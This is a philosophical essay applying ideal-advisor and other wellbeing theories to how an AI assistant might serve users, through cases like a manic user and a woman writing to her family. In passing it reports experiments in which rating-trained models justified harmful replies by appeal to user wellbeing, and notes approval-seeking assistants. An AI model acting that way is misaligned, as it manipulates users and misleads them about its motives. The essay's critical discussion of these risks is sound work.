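A woman who wants to see a film tonight needs to look up the session times. Doing so is good for her, but a fully informed version of her would already know the times and have no wish to look them up. Versions 2 to 4 all fail in this case because they rely on what someone who already has the facts would want.

This is a serious problem for an assistant, because much of its work is telling people things they don't know, and a fully informed user would not want to be told anything. Taken literally, version 4 would give an assistant no reason to answer a factual question.

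To avoid the problem, Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no failures in choosing means to his ends. He sets aside what A+ wants for himself and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances.

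*Version 5: x is good for S if and only if S's improved self, considering S's actual situation, would want S to want x or pursue it.*

The film-goer's improved self knows that the actual woman doesn't know the times, and would want her to look them up. Philosophers call an account ideal-advisor theory if it defines a person's good as what their improved self would want for their actual self. Railton describes a person's good roughly as "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing."

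Under versions 2 to 4, S should imitate her improved self, while under version 5 she should take its advice. Imitation goes wrong whenever the improvement changes what a person can enjoy or use. Heathwood quotes James Griffin, who says that giving him caviar now would be no favour, even if he would love it after training his palate. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines a labourer with little education whose improved self has learned mathematics and loves difficult problems. A difficult problem would be a poor present for the labourer, but his improved self might want him to take a beginners' course, if he would enjoy that, or to spend the evening doing something else.

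An assistant could easily make the same mistake by recommending whatever the user would enjoy if they had an expert's knowledge. It would then send beginners to lectures they couldn't follow. A good teacher considers both what a student can do now and what they could learn to like.

However, advice needs an aim, and Shemmer points out that Railton's version doesn't specify one. In his example, John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, which shows what would suit John rather than what is good for the neighbour. S's improved self could differ from her enough to have similarly self-serving wishes about her. Simply requiring the improved self to want what is good for S may make the definition circular.

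Shemmer proposes, as a minimum condition, that the improved self must be able to justify its advice to S or, failing that, to someone S has good reason to trust. This is a sensible requirement for an assistant too. A manic user may reject every reason for keeping his savings, but his doctor or sister could judge whether those reasons are good.

### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton's main example is Lonnie, who feels miserable while travelling abroad. He wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He is homesick but also dehydrated, which people often can't tell from how they feel. In Railton's example, milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse, while plenty of clear fluids would soon help.

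Suppose Lonnie tells an assistant that his stomach is upset and asks where he can buy milk. Under version 1, the assistant gives him directions to a shop. Under version 5, it goes by what Lonnie-Plus would advise, knowing that Lonnie is dehydrated, how unappealing he would find clear fluids, and what will happen if he goes without them. Railton thinks Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, or at least to drink them. So the assistant should mention that travellers often get dehydrated, warn him that milk may make it worse, and suggest water or another clear drink. Version 5 doesn't settle whether the assistant should still direct him to the milk if he insists, which is a question about permission.

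This reply serves a goal Lonnie already has, since he wants the milk partly to feel better. The philosopher Donald Hubin describes a similar request from a friend who wants only to make as much money as possible in the stock market. She believes shares in a company called Megamotors are a good investment, but Hubin knows they will crash. He says it would be perverse to advise her to buy them because she believes in them. She wants help making money, and acting on her mistaken belief would lose it.

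The assistant knows much less than Lonnie-Plus. If Lonnie had asked only for the nearest shop that sells milk, nothing in his request would have suggested that he was ill, and the assistant would have been right to give him directions. It would be unreasonable to question everyone who wants milk about their hydration. Version 5 can therefore be correct about what is good for Lonnie even when the assistant has no reason to suspect that he wants the wrong drink.

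Railton thinks facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear fluids good for him. Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to have them because he knows those facts, but his wanting them doesn't make them good. Railton compares this with radioactive decay, where a perfectly informed physicist would give the right odds, but physics determines what the odds are. An assistant may therefore not need to simulate Lonnie-Plus. Ordinary knowledge about dehydration is enough in Lonnie's case, though ordinary knowledge would be much less help to the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart.

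In their post, crazy88 and a co-author make a related distinction between defining a person's good and estimating it. A definition has to give a plausible answer in every case, while a method of estimation only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. A developer could think Railton's definition is wrong and still find "What would she want me to do if she knew?" a useful question for an assistant to consider.

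Railton adds a second traveller, Tad, who has the same condition but wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Railton says this is because Tad's wants fitted his interests better, whether through knowledge or luck. He expects that people who act on wants that fit their interests will tend to be more satisfied with their lives. Developers can check whether users feel better, as the UK trial of personal advice did, even though they can't observe a user's improved self.

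### What a designer has to choose

Version 5 refers to an "improved self" without specifying the improvements. A developer who wanted to build an assistant on it would have to choose at least the following settings:

- How much information the improved self has. Railton gives it everything about the person and their environment, while Harsanyi requires only the relevant facts. Correcting one known error is far more practical than either.
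- How the information reaches it. Reading a statistic, imagining the outcome and going over it repeatedly may have different effects on what a person wants. The order could matter too. Railton suggests getting to full information through a series of small changes in belief, but admits that it is "a big 'if'" whether their order makes no difference.
- Which faults in reasoning to remove. Railton removes cognitive errors and failures to choose effective means, while Harsanyi also removes the influence of disruptive emotions, compulsion and self-deception.
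- Which traits stay fixed. These might include the person's body, tastes, temperament, relationships and deepest values.
- Which moment the preferences come from. Sidgwick asks what the person would want now, but a designer could choose the person as they were last year, or as they will be after a night's sleep.
- What the improved self is trying to do when it gives advice, and to whom it must be able to justify that advice.

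Sobel's reason for improving preferences offers some help with these choices. The aim, he argues, is to give people an accurate idea of what their options would be like. He compares it to a careful ice cream tasting, in which people clear their palates between flavours and nobody tries to steer them towards a particular one. A designer can check each proposed improvement against this aim. Telling someone what a medicine does makes their picture of the options more accurate, but making them dislike risk does not. A designer who adds a dislike of risk because it leads to safer choices is steering the person towards particular options.

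The traits are harder to settle, because information can change people in ways it doesn't require. In another of Shemmer's cases, a man's improved self converts to a religion, which is consistent with the facts but not required by them, and then wants the actual man to convert too. The man could reasonably refuse. Railton acknowledges the general problem and compares it to a measuring instrument that disturbs what it measures. Giving someone the knowledge and abilities of A+ may change the interests that a designer hoped to discover.

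The LessWrong post distinguishes two ways to describe the improved self. An *idealised* person simply has certain qualities, such as perfect logic, while an *extrapolated* person is what someone would become through a particular process. Most people will never meet anything like A+, but they do sleep, sober up, read labels and talk things over with friends. A designer who describes the improved self through processes like these can therefore sometimes wait and see what the person says afterwards.

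### The account applied to the four users

Every version after the first helps the woman with the medicine label, who presumably wouldn't want the reminder if she knew the dose was four times the daily limit. Version 5 also explains why the assistant should get her to check the label, since her informed self would want her to do so even though that self has no need to check it.

The wingsuit flyer's improved self would want him to go ahead, perhaps with some advice about instructors. But the designer could change this result by specifying the improved self badly. If the improved self vividly imagines crashing but not flying, it will tell him to stay at home. Sidgwick's forecast avoids this error because it covers every option, including staying at home for the summer and regretting it. And if the designer assumes that being rational means being cautious, the improved self won't share the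 flyer's love of the sport.

Harsanyi mentions that Freud, in his last and very painful illness, refused strong painkillers because he preferred to think clearly. He presumes that most patients would choose the painkillers. Well-informed people can want different things, and an account that gave them all the same careful preferences would lose its connection with what the person it was supposed to help prefers.

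The manic user's improved preferences depend on whether the designer treats his mania as a trait to keep or a disturbance to remove. Vividly imagining next year without any savings might change his mind, but he may be unable to take that prospect seriously during the episode. Harsanyi's condition about state of mind gives the designer a reason to ask what he would want when well.

Even then, imitation and advice can lead to different actions. When well, the man might like the business idea enough to invest a small sum. But he might not trust himself to stop there during an episode, and so want his manic self to leave the savings alone and get some sleep. Railton has A+ consider what he would want if he were in A's condition. This has to mean judging the condition without sharing it, because if A+ took on the mania, he might want the transfer too.

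The woman writing to her family is the hardest case. On Railton's account, her improved self would know her own history, including the months of conversations with the assistant, and that might be enough to make her doubt the letter. But she could also know exactly how she came to resent her family and still resent them. Brandt's procedure would then count her desire to break with them as rational, because she still had it when she knew the facts.

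Sidgwick's "now" doesn't help her either, because it refers to a time after the conversations. Before they began, her informed self might have wanted her to stay close to her family and spend fewer evenings with the assistant. The earlier and later improved selves could know the same facts and reason equally well, but still give her opposite advice because they care about different things. Version 5 has no rule for choosing between them.

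## Testing the account against its objections

Most critics of ideal-advisor theory object to how much the improved self has to know. One impossible case can refute the theory as a definition of wellbeing. A designer can still use it as a guide if asking what the user would want if healthy and informed usually leads an assistant to better answers than asking what the user requested. Several of the objections below defeat only the definition, but a few are also problems for the theory's use as a guide.

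### Knowing what every life is like

An improved self has to know what each of two lives is like to tell you which would be better for you, and reading a description may not be enough. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable, partly because it is hard to see how anyone could get this knowledge.

If the improved self learns about your possible lives by living them one after another, the earlier lives will affect how it experiences the later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss. After many kisses, you can no longer experience one as someone who has never kissed anybody would. Similarly, someone who remembers being a famous singer can't discover what village life is like for a person who has never left the village.

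Amnesia might help. The improved self could live one life, forget it, live the next with a fresh mind, and recover all the memories at the end to compare them. But a single mind would then hold all the memories. The first kiss would be one memory among thousands, and the improved self would have lost the outlook that made it exciting. Suddenly remembering ten thousand lives might also drive the improved self mad, or make them so strange that we would have no reason to trust their preferences.

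Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that the idea of a fully informed judge is coherent. In a review, Norlin (1995) explains her argument by comparing ways of living with flavours of ice cream. Trying liquorice ice cream leaves your tastes much as they were, so you can go on to try peach. But most people could fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others only if they were already sympathetic, and a life of resolute obtuseness only if they were obtuse. A judge who could appreciate both would be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

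Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), also argues that the limits the account removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, a free afternoon is precious to a tired parent. The parent's improved self, with unlimited powers of thought and no need for rest, might know this without being able to feel it.

Norlin replies that Rosati never shows that the judge is impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. He also replies, more usefully for a designer, that her arguments apply only to accounts that require *full* information, meaning everything there is to know about a person's options. That leaves out an account based on what a person would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

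An assistant can therefore usually help a user without the impossible judge who has lived all of that user's possible lives. The woman who misread the medicine label, for example, only needs to be told one fact. The difficulty remains for choices that people can judge only by living with the outcome, such as having a first child.

David Velleman objected, in a 1988 paper on Brandt, that the same facts can be represented in many ways, and that different representations can move people differently. This objection applies even to small decisions. The wingsuit flyer could read the death rate as a percentage, watch a film of a fatal crash, or listen to a widow, and all three could be accurate. If he would still want to fly after reading the percentage but not after watching the film, there is no single answer to what he would want if he "vividly appreciated the facts".

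Sobel's test is that information should give people a true idea of what their options would be like. This rules out showing only a plane crash, because most flights don't end in one. But sometimes more than one presentation passes, and an assistant has to choose what to say. A designer could have the assistant describe an important choice in two or three fair ways and see whether the user's preference stays the same. If it changes with the wording, the preference is weaker than it looked.

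### Why listen to the improved self?

Rosati's other objection is that even if the improved self exists and knows everything it should, the actual person may not care what it wants. In Norlin's summary, the example is someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her improved self must be able to empathise with them to grasp how much this hurts them. If she lacks that ability, she could say that the new knowledge has made her improved self a different person. She may be as unmoved by its wishes as someone who hates chocolate would be to hear that an imaginary chocolate-loving version of himself wants him to order chocolate pie.

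Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, traces the trouble with these theories to two intuitions that make them attractive. The motivational intuition is that a person's good must be connected to what moves them, and the epistemic intuition is that people should know what they are choosing. Loeb thinks no theory satisfies both, because adding knowledge risks losing the connection to the person's motives, while protecting that connection means leaving the person partly ignorant. Someone could drop the motivational intuition and say that people simply desire their own good, whatever it turns out to be. Loeb replies that it is unclear why anyone would have that desire if their good might have nothing to do with what they care about.

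According to Shemmer, Rosati is not sure how strong her own objection is. She allows that the improved self could have authority over us without being the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as it addresses the concerns that made us want a better-informed view. Sobel, who had become more sympathetic to these accounts by 2009, points out that people ask locals which restaurants are good. It would be strange for a traveller to refuse to ask because the desires he might form on hearing the answer seemed alien to him.

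Restaurants are an easy case, since the traveller already wants a good dinner. Rosati worries about changes in the kind of person someone is. She thinks the account can't handle these properly because it identifies a person with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that we can count those ideals among the person's motives. The blunt friend then has a reason of her own to listen to her more sympathetic self if she wishes she were kinder, but the objection stands if she has no such wish.

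Norlin calls it an empirical question whether ordinary people would care about their improved self's wishes, and a developer could investigate it by asking them. Most people would probably care about what they would want if they had read the label correctly, but much less about what they would want with a new personality. This favours small improvements to the self. An assistant also has to talk to the actual user, who has little reason to take its advice if its reasons don't connect with anything she cares about.

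Sobel's most alarming objection is that an improved version of you might have changed so much that it would think you were better off dead. Used to being almost perfect, it might see your actual life as you would see life after a severe brain injury. Allowing this conclusion would be a serious flaw in an account of wellbeing, and an AI system that acted on it would be even more dangerous.

Yudkowsky suspects that the improved self is making a common human mistake, judging outcomes as gains or losses from where it stands. People typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, and to a near-perfect being, an ordinary human life looks like an enormous loss. Yudkowsky would have the improved self value outcomes directly, and would give it an accurate model of how the actual person experiences things. It would then see that the person quite enjoys their life, and that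 modest improvements would please them a great deal.

This answers the objection if the improved self judges the user's life harshly because it makes the wrong comparison. But it could compare correctly and still judge harshly because its standards are higher. A designer can reduce that risk by keeping the improved self's tastes and abilities close to the user's. If the improved self still concludes that a reasonably contented person should die, it is sensible to suspect that the model of that self is wrong.

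### Advice that nobody can check

Shemmer requires the improved self to be able to justify its advice to you or to someone you have good reason to trust. He himself objects that this requirement rules out much sound advice.

Some advice easily passes this test. If your glass contains petrol rather than gin, someone can show you that it is petrol, and you already want to stay alive. Advice that depends on the improved self's private experience passes less easily. Shemmer imagines being in the mood for an action film and going to the latest James Bond. He has a terrible time, because watching it makes him want something subtler, and a drama would have been much better for him. His improved self has seen the Bond film and knows this, but had no evidence to show him beforehand, since he wanted a good action film and this was one. The account therefore doesn't imply that wanting to see the drama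 would have been good for him, though it seems obvious that it would.

A more serious case involves a man who hates gay people. His improved self spent two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man, came to respect him, and now wants to move to San Francisco. The improved self thinks the actual man would be happier without his prejudice, and Shemmer expects most readers to agree. But the actual man would conclude that his improved self had gone mad on the island, and nobody he trusted would tell him otherwise.

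Shemmer gives three reasons why experiences like these can't support the advice:

- They may not connect with anything the person already wants. If you have only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, your improved self's love of vanilla doesn't show that vanilla serves any goal of yours.
- Nobody can check them. The improved self may say that mango gives it exactly the delight you once got from ice cream, but neither you nor anyone else can compare the two feelings.
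- The improved self's tastes can change. It may prefer mango today and something else next year, so advice that followed its tastes would give no settled answer about what is good for you.

He concludes that we must either reject the account or accept a narrower idea of a person's good, limited to what their present goals and publicly available information support.

The film case is less of a problem for an assistant than for the definition of wellbeing. If the assistant has talked a user out of an action film five times and he has enjoyed the alternative every time, he has good reason to trust it the sixth time, even if it can't explain why. Shemmer anticipates a reply like this, which assumes that people have a standing desire for pleasure. He objects that a desire theory was supposed to explain what pleasure and wellbeing are, so relying on pleasure makes the theory circular. That is a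 fair objection to a definition, but an assistant choosing a film can assume that the user wants to enjoy the evening.

Track records won't help the man with the prejudice, since he would never take the first piece of advice. Even so, designers would do well to keep something like Shemmer's limit. In the experiments that trained assistants on users' ratings, a model's output justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Such excuses would be easier to catch under a rule that the user, or someone the user trusts, must be able to check the reasons for important advice. However, the rule will sometimes leave people with wants that make their lives worse.

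### Why improve preferences at all?

David Enoch argued in "Why Idealize?" (2005) that the account undermines itself. He compares it to keeping a watch's battery charged. You do this because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch with a flat battery may get it wrong. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct and you would have no such reason to maintain it. Desire theorists say that a thing is good for a person because the person wants it. If so, Enoch asks, why do the person's wants need improving? If the answer is that improved wants are more accurate, they must be accurate about something other than the wants themselves, and that other thing is what makes things good.

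A defender could say that improved preferences fit our judgements better, as with the doomed marriage to a high school sweetheart. Enoch replies that people could devise any number of theories to fit those judgements, and that a theory needs a further reason in its favour. A defender could also point out that people ordinarily try to learn more before they decide what is good for them. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact to discover. His one concession is to defenders who want to revise the ordinary idea of value rather than describe it, but it is a large one, since Sobel counts many of the account's leading defenders among them.

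Sobel agrees that there is an independent fact, but says it is about what the option would be like, not whether it is good. A desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, a desire for something other than the real option. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants a happy marriage to him, which isn't available. Correcting her picture lets her respond to the marriage she would really get, and her response can still be what makes it good or bad for her. Sobel also doubts that anyone rigged the theory to give answers they already believed, since someone trying to do that would be unlikely to choose an improved self whose wishes are so hard to work out.

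I find Sobel's reply persuasive for ignorance, and a designer can mostly ignore the rest of the dispute.

The assistant should tell the user what is on the label, whether better information reveals what is good for her or helps to determine it.

Sobel's reply, however, justifies only those improvements that give people a truer picture of their options. It justifies setting aside the manic user's present wants if he can't imagine being broke. But if he imagines it accurately and the episode keeps him from minding, a truer picture gives no reason to set those wants aside. Harsanyi's requirement that the person be in a suitable state of mind therefore needs some other justification, such as that the episode is an illness or that the man rejects its influence when he is well.

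### Too many improved selves

Sobel's "too many voices" objection is that a person's improved selves could disagree. What people want changes as they learn and live, so there may be many well-informed versions of, for example, the woman writing to her family, and no way to tell which of them decides what is good for her.

In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) illustrates the problem with a woman he calls Greenie. She wants health, friendship and interesting work, and she very much wants to protect the environment. Her ideal selves include a marine biologist, a conservationist, an investor in green technology and someone who blows up coal-fired power stations. All of them are fully informed and reason perfectly from values she already has, yet the conservationist and the bomber find each other appalling.

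One way to choose among Greenie's possible ideal selves is to pick the one most like the actual Greenie. Horne objects that there are many ways to measure likeness, such as by the number or strength of the desires preserved, and that several ideal selves could tie on any of them. He also asks why closeness to the actual Greenie should matter, when her preferences needed improving because she is often wrong. A designer can answer that an assistant predicts what Greenie would want after learning one new fact much better than what she would want after ten years at sea, so the nearer self is usually the safer guess.

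The ideal selves could also vote, but the result may depend on the voting rule. Suppose there are seven of them and three possible careers. Three rank investment first, then climate science, then marine biology. Two rank marine biology first, then climate science, then investment. The other two rank climate science first, then marine biology, then investment. If each votes for its favourite, investment wins with three votes, even though four of the seven rank it last. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so climate science wins with nine points, while the other two careers get six each.

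Horne is fairly confident that some voting rule could overcome the technical problems. His main objection is that the actual Greenie could never work out the result, and might not care about it if she did, because the selves on the winning side could have different reasons for their votes.

He prefers to let her choose which ideal self to trust, because all the candidates are informed and coherent. People do something similar when they pick a role model, or turn down a job because they don't want to become the person it would make them. She can't switch freely between selves, though, because once she has committed herself to a plan, her later ideal selves have to take account of that commitment and of what she has already put into it.

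An assistant could use a modest version of this by describing a few well-informed options and letting the user choose. That would suit the wingsuit flyer and most people who want career advice. It would not protect the manic user, who would be choosing during the episode and might well pick the boldest ideal self.

### Extrapolating a person's wishes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a procedure of this kind for a very advanced AI, applied to humanity as a whole. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had characters closer to the ones they would like to have ("extrapolated"), and it would act only where those wishes largely agree ("coherent"). *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of an AI that protects people from being killed by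 a rogue machine but leaves them to choose their own pizza toppings.

To extrapolate what a single person would want, the AI models that person with more knowledge, more arguments considered, and a better understanding of themselves, perhaps with more self-control. Someone who wants revenge on another family might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to societies. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes for everyone's good might change his mind if he could see how much he resents the people who wear them. Arbital acknowledges that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others, and the manic user's case depends on the answer.

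Yudkowsky offers this account as something a machine could at least approximate. Telling a chess program to make "good moves" is useless, but telling it to look for moves that lead to a won position gives it something to calculate, even if it can't search every line of play. He wants an equally usable description of helping people. The description need not assume that people's preferences are consistent. An example on Arbital involves someone choosing pizza toppings who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. You could still help by offering all three at once, or by explaining the circle and asking again. It would not help to give this person your own favourite topping, or to give a vegetarian pepperoni because it would taste best.

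Arbital describes the whole proposal as far too difficult for a first attempt at building advanced AI, because even phrases like "know more" contain hidden value judgements. It also warns against repeatedly adjusting the extrapolation until the answers look right, because the version that finally passes after a dozen attempts is likely to be the one whose remaining flaws are hidden.

With Sobel's objections in mind, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson applied the idea to a single person. In their proposal, a computer simulates many versions of the person, starting from different times in their life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions then sit in a parliament and vote on what the actual person should do. They can trade with each other, so a version that cares a lot about one decision can give way on others in return for support.

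The parliament deals fairly well with the problem of too many voices, since it is meant for members who disagree. It also avoids the amnesia model, because each member follows only one path, so nobody has to live every life, forget it and remember it again. And if one member comes to think the actual person would be better off dead, the others can outvote it.

Members of the parliament still have to vote on lives they haven't lived, and the amnesia model was supposed to remove that ignorance. The designer also has to allocate the seats, and could decide the outcome without noticing. The parliament may vote to send the letter if most members begin after the woman's months of conversation with the assistant, and against sending it if most begin before.

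A 2023 Arbital note, which credits Thomas Cederborg, describes another risk, this one from bargaining. In Nick Bostrom's original version of the parliament, if the members can't agree, one of them becomes dictator at random. Suppose 1% of members want to make things terrible for everyone else, and that this would be 100 times as bad as a good outcome would be good. Even if every other dictator would bring about the good outcome, the expected value of failing to agree is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the rest would do better to give up everything in return for being left alone. The note is about a parliament of different people, but a parliament of selves could have the same problem if a few of them hated who the person had become. The remedy is to start the bargaining from a baseline other than a random dictator.

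Yudkowsky denies that the best judge of a life is always someone who has lived it. If he became addicted to heroin, for example, he would think taking it was an excellent idea. An improved version of him should know that, but he doesn't want it to treat his overpowering craving as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather judge the possible futures by his current values, including the new desires he would have in those futures.

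A developer may correctly predict that a user would hate to lose an AI companion app after a month of using it. That prediction alone is no reason to get her to start using it.

Yudkowsky concedes that this moves the difficulty without removing it. The improved self has to care about what happens to future selves, including whether they get what they want, without taking on their cravings at full strength. The method also relies on the person's current values being a fair standard for judging those selves. Yudkowsky's were when he considered heroin, but the manic user's may not be. If an assistant asks him tonight to judge the calmer man he could be next month, with his savings intact and no new business, he may well reject that future self as too dull.

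## Comparing accounts that do not rest on improved preferences

An objective list theorist can argue that the manic user should keep his savings because the transfer puts his security and health at risk, and these are good for him even if he finds them dull. This argument does not depend on what any version of him would want. Other critics of improved preferences would look at what he values over his whole life, how he fares after the conversation, or how a good assistant ought to treat him.

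### Goods that do not depend on wanting

An objective list appeals to designers because an assistant can't change what counts as good for users by changing what they want. If friendship is good for people whether or not they want it, it remains good for a user whom the assistant has talked out of wanting friends. Developers can also use the list to decide what to look for, such as whether users sleep, see their friends and learn things, without modelling an improved self.

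Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, make a broad proposal in this spirit in *Positive Alignment*. They want developers to train AI systems to support human flourishing as well as to avoid harm. By flourishing they mean things like health, life satisfaction, purpose, good character and close relationships, in a mix that varies between cultures and stages of life. Their assistant would help a user finish a task while teaching her to do it alone next time. It would also remember her long-term projects and give them more weight than an impulsive request. If the manic user had mentioned earlier that he was saving for a house, the assistant would remind him of that goal.

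They don't commit to an objective list, though. They add a fourth family of theory to the usual three: perfectionism, on which people flourish by exercising human capacities well and developing virtues such as courage and practical wisdom. They decline to choose among the four because the goods support one another. Virtues help people reach their goals, and reaching them brings satisfaction and happiness. That is often true, but a designer needs a theory mostly for cases where the goods conflict, such as wingsuit flying, which takes courage and gives the flyer a lot of pleasure but could kill him.

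When goods conflict, Laukkonen and colleagues want users to decide for themselves what flourishing means for them. One person could choose a system that just follows instructions, and another a system that holds them to longer-term goals. Letting users decide protects the flyer, but it loses much of the advantage of a list, because the manic user could decide tonight that his flourishing consists in bold action. Laukkonen and colleagues ask, but do not answer, when a system may resist what a user says they want for the sake of that user's long-term flourishing.

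Shogenji (2025), in *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, sets out two standard complaints about objective lists. The first is alienation, since it is hard to see why something should be good for a person who is completely indifferent to it. The second is arbitrariness, since theorists disagree about what belongs on the list and often offer no principle for deciding. Shogenji suspects that their lists overlap partly because the theorists have similar backgrounds, and expects that a Zen monk would put far more weight on non-attachment. Laukkonen and colleagues point to values that recur across many cultures, including safety, relationships and agency, but accept that not everyone holds even these.

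Some philosophers try to avoid alienation by combining the two approaches, so that something benefits a person only if it is good and the person considers it good. On this view, having friends would not benefit a man who has no interest in them. But Shogenji thinks the arbitrariness remains, because someone still has to decide what is good.

### Succeeding by your own values

Tiberius, in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, looks for a middle path. She agrees with desire theorists that a person's good has to connect with their own outlook, but she bases it on values, which are more stable than desires. In her sense, you value something when your emotions and motivations towards it fit together and you think it matters to how your life is going. Lonnie's craving for milk doesn't meet this standard, but a woman who values being a parent does when she plans time with her child, enjoys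 it, and is disappointed to miss a ballet recital.

On her account, your life goes well to the extent that you succeed by the standards of your values, provided those values suit you emotionally and you can realise them together. Success depends partly on the facts, since you can believe you are a good friend and be wrong.

This lets Tiberius criticise someone's values without imagining a better-informed self or bringing in an outside list. Her example is a person with anorexia who values being thin above all else. Being thin conflicts with her health, which she very probably also values, and eventually with staying alive, without which she can't fulfil any value. The same reasoning helps with Hume's person who has all the facts and still wants to be hurt, because serious injury would usually damage much else the person cares about. The flyer risks injury for something he values. Whether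 that makes sense depends on the rest of his life, and he has more to weigh if he has two small children.

This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who values nothing that the injury would damage. In the extreme case, a person's only wish is for their life to go badly. Simple desire theories then contradict themselves. If the life goes badly, the wish comes true, so the life goes well, but if it goes well, the wish fails, so it goes badly. Theories based on what people value as good for themselves can avoid this paradox, but *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* (Davies, 2023) presents another that is meant to apply to them too. An assistant will hardly ever meet such a person, so this is mainly a problem for the definition.

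Two more of Tiberius's examples are closer to the problems users bring to an assistant. Bob values his work and his family, and each takes time from the other. An assistant that maximised one of these values might tell him to give up the other. Tiberius thinks he would probably end up worse off, since working all the time soon stops improving the work and is bad for his health. Jane values creativity and accomplishment and has devoted herself to writing novels, but she has no talent for it. To help her, someone would have to find another outlet for her creativity and judge whether she could ever come to care about it.

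Tiberius expects several quite different lives to be about equally good for most people. If she is right, it is no surprise that Greenie's ideal selves disagree about careers, and an assistant doesn't have to find the single best career.

Values also bear on how much an assistant should do for people. According to the University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'*, the philosopher Jason Raibley and his co-authors think wellbeing is most basically a matter of having values and realising them through one's own agency. If a man sends his wife an apology that Claude wrote, he may get the reconciliation he wanted, but he has done less of the apologising himself.

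The account's main weakness is that it is hard to apply. A helper has to work out what someone's core values are, how they fit together and which of them could change, and Tiberius concedes that this is in some ways harder than working out ideal preferences. She advises starting with what almost everyone values, such as health, friendship, close family ties and security, and being cautious about anything else.

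### Overriding a friend's view of her own good

A helper who is right about someone's values can still do harm by acting on them. Friends who criticise every choice soon stop hearing about them, and people who feel that a professional has ignored their values lose trust in the profession. In Oxford University's *Benefitting Friends and Idealized Theories of Well-Being* (2013), a recorded talk, Tiberius adds that a helper doesn't necessarily know more about a person's ideal self than that person does. Tiberius thinks it can make sense to discount or override a friend's values if:

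- the values are truly harmful to the friend
- the friend could change
- the relationship is suitable, which depends on trust, intimacy, tact and how far the two lives are intertwined
- the helper knows enough to judge all of this.

The more intrusive the help, the more strictly these conditions apply. Addiction or membership of a cult might justify overriding what someone currently values, because their health or life is in danger, but a friend's poor taste in boyfriends rarely justifies drastic intervention. The helper must both know the person well and mean well. Divorced partners may know each other better than anyone else does, but neither can assume that the other means well. Many parents mean well but still see their adult children as the children they once were.

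An AI assistant only partly meets these standards for a friend. The woman writing to her family has told her assistant a great deal and trusts it, but it has heard only her side and doesn't share her life. If its developers rewarded it for winning her approval, her trust may also be misplaced. The assistant could reasonably offer advice and alternatives, but it would need much better grounds for anything stronger.

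Even advice can go wrong. Tiberius imagines Joe, a gay evangelical Christian whose church rejects his sexuality. She would be inclined to talk him into joining another church. But he might be unable to give up his belief in damnation, or he might care less about romance than she assumes. Her suggestion might then convince him that she has no idea what his faith means to him. An AI assistant could easily make the same mistake by suggesting another church in its first reply.

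### Reshaping what you value

Shogenji also wants to keep wellbeing tied to people's own attitudes but, like Rosati, doubts that an improved self can provide that tie. Under his alternative, concurrent dual subjectivism, your life goes well at a given time to the extent that the world, as far as you are aware of it, matches what you value at that time. Valuing something here includes wanting it, enjoying it or believing it to be good.

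Full-information theorists ask whether you would have wanted an unfamiliar dish if you had known what it was like, whereas Shogenji asks whether you value it when you are eating it.

Most subjectivists can tell people how to get what they value, but not what to value. Shogenji argues that his theory can do both without appealing to an objective list. His formula suggests how it could do this. If a life goes well when the world and the person's values match, then a person can sometimes do better by changing their values. Jane, for example, could learn to care about something she does well instead of continuing to write novels that disappoint her. The advice to change would rest on how well her life would then go, judged by her new values.

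The theory also gives a reason to stop the manic user's transfer, without anyone having to decide whether the mania distorts his preferences. He values the business tonight, but if he recovers next month, he will value the savings and know they are gone. That loss counts against the transfer when we add up how his life goes over the year.

This account is much less reassuring about the people Sen described, because values that have adapted to a bleak life may match that life quite closely. Scoring an assistant on how well users' lives match their values would also give it an incentive to lower users' expectations, a risk that an objective list avoids.

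### Leaving the theory open

Perhaps a developer can benefit people without deciding what wellbeing is. Haybron and Tiberius (2015), in *Well-Being Policy*, argue that governments should take this approach, because respect for persons forbids them to impose any theory of wellbeing, subjective or objective. They argue that if a government promotes wellbeing at all, it should promote what its citizens see as good for them, which means pleasure for hedonists and excellence for followers of Aristotle. Haybron and Tiberius call these convictions "personal welfare values" and distinguish them from mere preferences.

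An assistant built on this idea would find out what each user thinks makes life go well, and help with that. This would suit both the flyer and the Zen monk. The distinction between values and preferences gives the manic user some protection, because his idea of a good life probably predates his business plan. But the designer still has to decide which of a user's statements express their values, which is difficult without a view of what the statements are evidence of. An assistant, unlike a government, may also talk to a user every evening, so it may have helped to create the view of her good that the woman writing to her family now holds.

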